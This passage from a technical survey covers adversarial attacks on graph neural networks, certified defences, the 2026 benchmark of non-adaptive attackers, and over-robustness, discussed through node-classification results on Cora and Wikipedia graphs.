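A second version assigns edges by node, so an attacker who adds a node with any number of links affects only one subgraph, but each changed edge between existing nodes counts twice. With 60 subgraphs on Cora ML, this version classified 67.5% of test papers correctly without an attack. Its certified accuracy at $P = 25$, which covers 12 edge changes, was 58.8%.

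These figures bracket the worst case. For 12 poisoned edges, the true worst-case accuracy of this model must satisfy

$$58.8\% \;\le\; R(12) \;\le\; 67.5\%.$$

The upper limit is the clean accuracy, because the attacker is allowed to change nothing. Metattack didn't lower it, since accuracy was still 67.5% after 20 changes and 66.1% after 40. A better attack or a better proof could narrow the gap between the upper and lower limits. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because the certificate allows the attacker to use all 12 changes on each paper separately, while a real global attack has to divide them among all the papers.

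Both limits have to apply to the same model, budget and type of attack. PGNNCert's 58.8% is therefore not a lower limit for the GCN that EvA reduced to 42.0%. That GCN has no certificate of its own, so we know only that its worst-case accuracy lies between 0% and 42.0%.

Another major reason the bracket is narrow is that the voting classifiers make little use of the graph. A Cora ML paper has between five and six neighbours on average. When its edges are divided among 60 subgraphs, such a paper has no neighbours in at least 54 of them, and there the classifiers can use only its own keywords. In the earlier tests on Cora, models that ignored the graph scored 62% to 65% at every edge budget. The data splits differ, but a certified 58.8% is not clearly better than ignoring the edges.

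### Attacking the certificate itself

An attacker can also try to take certificates away. Votes over random graphs have no convenient gradient, but EvA can use any measurable quantity as its score, including the share of nodes with a certificate.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tried this on an adversarially trained GPRGNN with randomised smoothing on Cora ML. The noise deleted each edge with probability 0.4 and added each missing edge with probability 0.001, and the certificates covered up to three deletions. To save time, they reused the same noisy graphs for every candidate attack and redrew the noise only for the flipped edges. They measured the final result without this shortcut.

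With a 5% budget, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so checking its accuracy on labelled papers would not have exposed the attack.

This doesn't contradict the proofs, because each certificate covers three deletions from the graph the defender computes it on, and the attacker made far more changes before the defender computed any certificates. The attack made the votes closer without changing the winner, so the predictions stayed correct but the defender could no longer prove them safe.

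## Testing with attackers who do not know the defence: the 2026 benchmark

Adaptive attacks and certificates concern the worst case, but a bank that installs a purifier may care more about ordinary fraudsters. These fraudsters rarely know which model the bank uses, let alone the model's parameters or the full customer graph. Some researchers therefore prefer to test defences against less informed attackers.

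In *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), Zheng, Zou and colleagues turned this preference into a set of rules. They argue that the most common real case is a model that a company has already trained and deployed in secret. Their attackers have the whole graph and the training labels, but don't know the model or the defence. The attackers act only after training, can query the model a limited number of times, and either change existing edges or add new nodes. Zheng and colleagues consider adding nodes more realistic, because changing existing edges requires access to them.

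The rules withhold less knowledge from attackers than they seem to. An attacker who has obtained a bank's entire graph and its labels could probably also find out which purifier the bank uses, since researchers publish the code for most purifiers. Zheng and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A purifier like Jaccard-GCN has nothing that corresponds to a key. Zheng and colleagues accept that nobody can keep a defence completely secret, and that a general defence should keep part of its robustness when attackers know something about it.

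Attackers can also learn about a system by using it. *Dagger* (2026) describes an attacker who sees only the predicted classes and whose queries are limited to 5% of the victim's training graph. The attacker trains a copy that imitates the victim, including its mistakes, and then designs attacks on the copy. If the victim contains a purifier, its answers reflect the purifier's decisions, so a good copy would imitate those as well, and an attacker who did not know the defence at first may learn about it this way.

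### How the 2026 benchmark works

Ngo and colleagues published the largest test with uninformed attackers in May 2026. It used 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were to tune the models and 98,960 to evaluate the attacks. They tuned every model for accuracy on clean data, as a company would before deploying it, whereas many earlier attacks had been tested on models with fixed settings. Tuning changed an attack's success rate by about five percentage points on average, and by up to 19.

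The 2026 benchmark tested seven attacks, including Nettack, PGD and PRBCD, on four undefended networks and nine defences. Three of the defences, Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and GARNET, are purifiers from earlier sections. The six graphs are Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, the arXiv graph and two graphs of linked Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel, in which neighbours usually belong to different classes. On the arXiv graph, only three attacks and two undefended networks finished within the 120-hour limit, so the results for defences come from the other five graphs.

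All the attacks are local, with a budget of one to five edges per target. In each run, the testers picked 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly:

- the 10 with the most neighbours
- the 10 with the fewest neighbours
- the 10 with the largest margins
- the 10 with the smallest margins
- 10 at random.

The score is the share of these targets that the model misclassifies after the attack, so lower is better for the defence.

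Earlier researchers had mostly copied Nettack's selection of 10 high-margin nodes, 10 low-margin nodes and 20 random ones. Few nodes in a citation graph have many neighbours, so this selection mostly misses those that do. Adding degree as a criterion lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 points on average, and by 26 points for PRBCD in one test on PubMed.

The new selection isn't representative of Cora's test papers either, because the 10 best-connected papers make up a fifth of the targets but less than half a percent of the test papers. The scores are useful for comparing models on the same mix of targets, but they don't measure the chance that an attack on a random paper will succeed.

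### Purifiers against attacks made for a GCN

GNNGuard performed best on the three citation graphs, with an average misclassification rate of 5.0% across the seven evasion attacks when one edge was changed. The table compares the purifiers with an undefended GCN, whose averages are calculated from its results for each attack.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 26.7% | 25.4% | 30.6% |
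| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8% | 19.6% | 28.5% |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

Jaccard-GCN helped surprisingly little, even though none of the attackers knew about it. GNNGuard's rate rose with the budget, reaching 17.6% with five changed edges (averaged over evasion and poisoning), but Jaccard-GCN's reached 50.9%.

These differences are large, and an organisation that expects only ready-made attacks could reasonably prefer GNNGuard on such graphs. But six of the seven attackers computed their changes on a GCN or a simplified version of one. The seventh used no model and produced the most surprising result.

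Ngo and colleagues designed this attack, L¹D-RND, as a simple baseline. For each change, the attacker flips a coin to decide whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, the attacker draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, the attacker samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the one with the highest influence score, which is the sum of the features of that neighbour and the nodes around it. The attack uses no gradients and no surrogate model. Attacking 50 targets on Cora took 0.17 seconds, compared with 159 seconds for PRBCD.

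L¹D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models on the citation graphs, but it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings against defended models. It was most successful against GRAND, which misclassified 63.5% of the targets on Cora when the attack changed two edges per target. The figure was 30.0% for Nettack and 21.7% for PRBCD.

Running only the sophisticated attacks would have made GRAND look more than twice as robust as it was. The most likely explanation is that those attacks were optimised against the wrong model. Ngo and colleagues add that many defences seem to be designed for carefully optimised changes and handle simple ones less well.

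They also attribute part of the success to well-connected nodes, because a version of the attack that only adds edges often did as well as the full attack. The purifier results are consistent with the earlier findings about hubs. L¹D-RND was the second most effective attack on GARNET, which builds a reduced-rank graph, but always the least effective on Jaccard-GCN, which ignores degree.

### Well-connected nodes

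Even without a defence, the attacks rarely succeeded on nodes with many neighbours. Under poisoning on the citation graphs, average misclassification of these nodes ranged from 5% to 28%. Under the three strongest evasion attacks on Cora, average misclassification fell from 88% for nodes with one neighbour to 61% for those with five and 6% for those with 14, although the decline was not smooth.

Zheng and colleagues had found the same pattern on a graph of about 660,000 academic papers. They divided the test papers into three groups by number of neighbours and attacked an undefended GAT by adding malicious nodes. Accuracy fell from 59.9% to 42.4% on the group with the fewest neighbours, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% on the group with the most.

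Part of this comes from the budget, because Ngo and colleagues allow the same number of changes for every target. One false edge makes up half the neighbourhood of a paper that had a single citation, but only a fifteenth if the paper had 14. A budget proportional to degree would give an attacker targeting the second paper 14 times as many changes. The results therefore show that well-connected nodes take more false edges to attack, which is useful to know if each one costs a fraudster money or risks discovery. They don't show that such nodes are safe from an attacker who can add more edges.

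Ngo and colleagues suggest that defenders concentrate on nodes with few neighbours. A purifier could be stricter with these nodes, but it would risk deleting a node's only genuine edge.

### A perfect score from an empty graph

On Chameleon, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was 0% under every attack at every budget because it deleted all the edges. Linked pages in this graph are often too dissimilar to pass its filter.

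A purifier that deletes the whole graph can get a perfect score, because the testers choose targets only from the nodes that the model classifies correctly *before* the attack. Suppose the classifier, left with only the pages' text, gets 30% of them right. All 50 targets then come from that 30%. An attacker who changes edges can't affect them if the purifier deletes the new edges too, so the model scores a perfect 0%, the same as a model with 90% clean accuracy that resisted every attack.

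On Squirrel, the other Wikipedia graph, GNNGuard averaged 31.4% with one changed edge, the second-worst of the eight defences tested there. Going by these scores alone, GNNGuard is unbeatable on one Wikipedia graph and poor on the other.

Ngo and colleagues recognise the Chameleon result as a sign of fragility, but they interpret other low scores inconsistently. They call RUNG, which reduces the weight of suspicious edges, the best defence on the Wikipedia graphs because most attacks on it succeeded only about 2% of the time. Elsewhere they treat the drop in its attack success rate, from 18.6% on citation graphs to 1.5% on Wikipedia graphs, as instability. A low rate could mean either that the model resists attacks or that it barely uses the edges. Reporting each score with the model's clean accuracy and the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the graph would distinguish these explanations.

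Knowing the defence wouldn't help an attacker here either, if the purifier deletes everything. An adaptive test needs the same two comparisons.

### Why adaptive PRBCD made little difference

Ngo and colleagues found only marginal differences between their adaptive version of PRBCD and the ordinary one. This result seems to conflict with the 2022 re-test, in which adaptive attacks cut robustness scores by about 40% on average.

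However, they ran the comparison on only two defences, and neither is a purifier. RobustGCN is the defence that earlier sections call RGCN. ElasticGNN changes how the network smooths information between neighbours, so that it tolerates large differences across a few edges. These are their misclassification rates under evasion on Cora:

| Edges changed | RobustGCN, non-adaptive | RobustGCN, adaptive | ElasticGNN, non-adaptive | ElasticGNN, adaptive |
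|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4% | 27.7% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
| 2 | 58.0% | 49.3% | 32.0% | 30.7% |
| 5 | 64.9% | 62.9% | 50.4% | 50.1% |

(One caption in the appendix labels the non-adaptive version as adaptive. The ElasticGNN figures match the non-adaptive ones in the benchmark's other results, which settles which is which.)

The adaptive attack on RobustGCN did less damage than the non-adaptive one, by almost nine points with two changed edges. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the graph made for a GCN, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least as well. The gap seems too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that the adaptive search went wrong. On Squirrel, the adaptive version did more damage in some settings, by five points in one.

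Ngo and colleagues describe replacing the model inside the attack, but not the later steps that Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend, which are repairing gradients and adjusting the loss and settings for each defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to deal with unstable gradients in their own poisoning attacks on the same defence. The same problem might have weakened PRBCD here, but nobody has checked.

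An adaptive attack on RobustGCN also had little to gain over the non-adaptive one. With one changed edge, PRBCD attacks designed for an undefended GCN made RobustGCN misclassify 32.4% of its targets, about the same as the GCN itself (32.1%). RobustGCN wasn't blocking those changes, so an attacker had nothing to work around. GNNGuard blocked most of them, and the same attack succeeded only 8.1% of the time. An attacker who chose edges that GNNGuard keeps might recover much of the 24-point difference from the undefended GCN. An adaptive attack would matter most against GNNGuard, but Ngo and colleagues didn't run one.

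They left such attacks out on purpose, but the small differences for RobustGCN and ElasticGNN can't justify using non-adaptive attacks to judge purifiers.

### Which question each test answers

A test with uninformed attackers estimates how many errors a defence prevents when attackers use existing tools and don't study the system. A bank could use it to predict the benefit of a purifier in the first months of use, if the attacks in the test resemble those the bank faces. The estimate may become less accurate over time, because fraudsters whose false links stop working have a reason to try others, and those who find links that the purifier keeps will continue using them.

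An adaptive test estimates how much protection remains once attackers have learned to adapt to the defence. It is the right test for a claim that the purifier's method is sound, or for choosing a defence that has to work for years. It may greatly underestimate the protection a purifier gives a system that only careless attackers target.

A tester can also give attackers a fixed number of queries and let them learn what they can, as in *Dagger*. Unlike the other two tests, this measures how long secrecy protects the system. Despite doubts about its adaptive test, the ProGAP paper, *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, at least lists non-adaptive and adaptive robustness as separate research questions. A single "robust accuracy" reported without specifying what the attacker knew can't answer either question.

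### When the attack changes the right answer

Whether an attack is realistic also depends on how many edges the attacker may change. Ngo and colleagues regard adding or removing a single edge as realistic, while other testers let an attacker change as many edges as the target has. After that many changes, the target's original class may no longer be the right answer.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. On a real graph, nobody can calculate a node's correct class after every change, so they generated artificial graphs with two classes from known probabilities. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of sharing an edge if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were in different classes. This gave each node roughly as many edges of each kind as in Cora. The researchers could also set how much the features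 of the two classes overlapped. Because they knew the probabilities, they could calculate a node's most likely class before and after an attack.

In this model, an edge to a node of one class is evidence for that class, with a strength of $\ln(0.63/0.15) \approx 1.44$. Suppose that a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, and that its features add 0.5 in favour of its own class. Leaving out the very weak evidence from missing edges, the total is

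$$(3 - 1) \times 1.44 + 0.5 = 3.38.$$

After the attacker adds two edges to the other class, the total is 0.5 and the original class is still more likely. A third edge lowers the total to −0.94. The best possible classifier would now change its answer, so the same change by the model should not count as an error.

The table shows how often the most likely class changed when the attacker linked a node to others of the opposite class:

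| Accuracy from features alone | 1 edge | 2 edges | 4 edges | As many edges as neighbours | Two more than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 83.4% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 47.0% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 92.6% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 21.9% | 51.7% |

The last column shows Nettack's original budget. Global budgets with no per-node limit can be even worse for the few papers where an attacker concentrates the changes.

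A model can therefore be too robust, keeping its old answer after the most likely class has changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. It made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack that links nodes with similar features, and 11.4% under Nettack. The attack budget was equal to the node's degree, and the features alone gave only 59% accuracy. The extreme case is a classifier that ignores the graph, which never changes its answer however strong the new evidence is. GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon is robustness of this kind.

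This doesn't excuse every failure under a large budget. A fraudster who fakes links to reliable customers is still unreliable, and the bank still loses money, even if the altered graph makes "reliable" the most likely conclusion. The calculation by Gosch and colleagues treats every edge as genuine evidence, whereas a purifier is meant to identify the fake ones. But if the fake edges are indistinguishable from genuine ones, no purifier can succeed, and a test that requires success will favour models that ignore their input.

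Smaller budgets, or limits on the changes at each node, reduce the problem without making the attacker less informed. Weakening the attack can make the problem worse. In the artificial graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that correcting for changed classes could alter the ranking of the models considerably under weak attacks, but did not alter it under strong ones.
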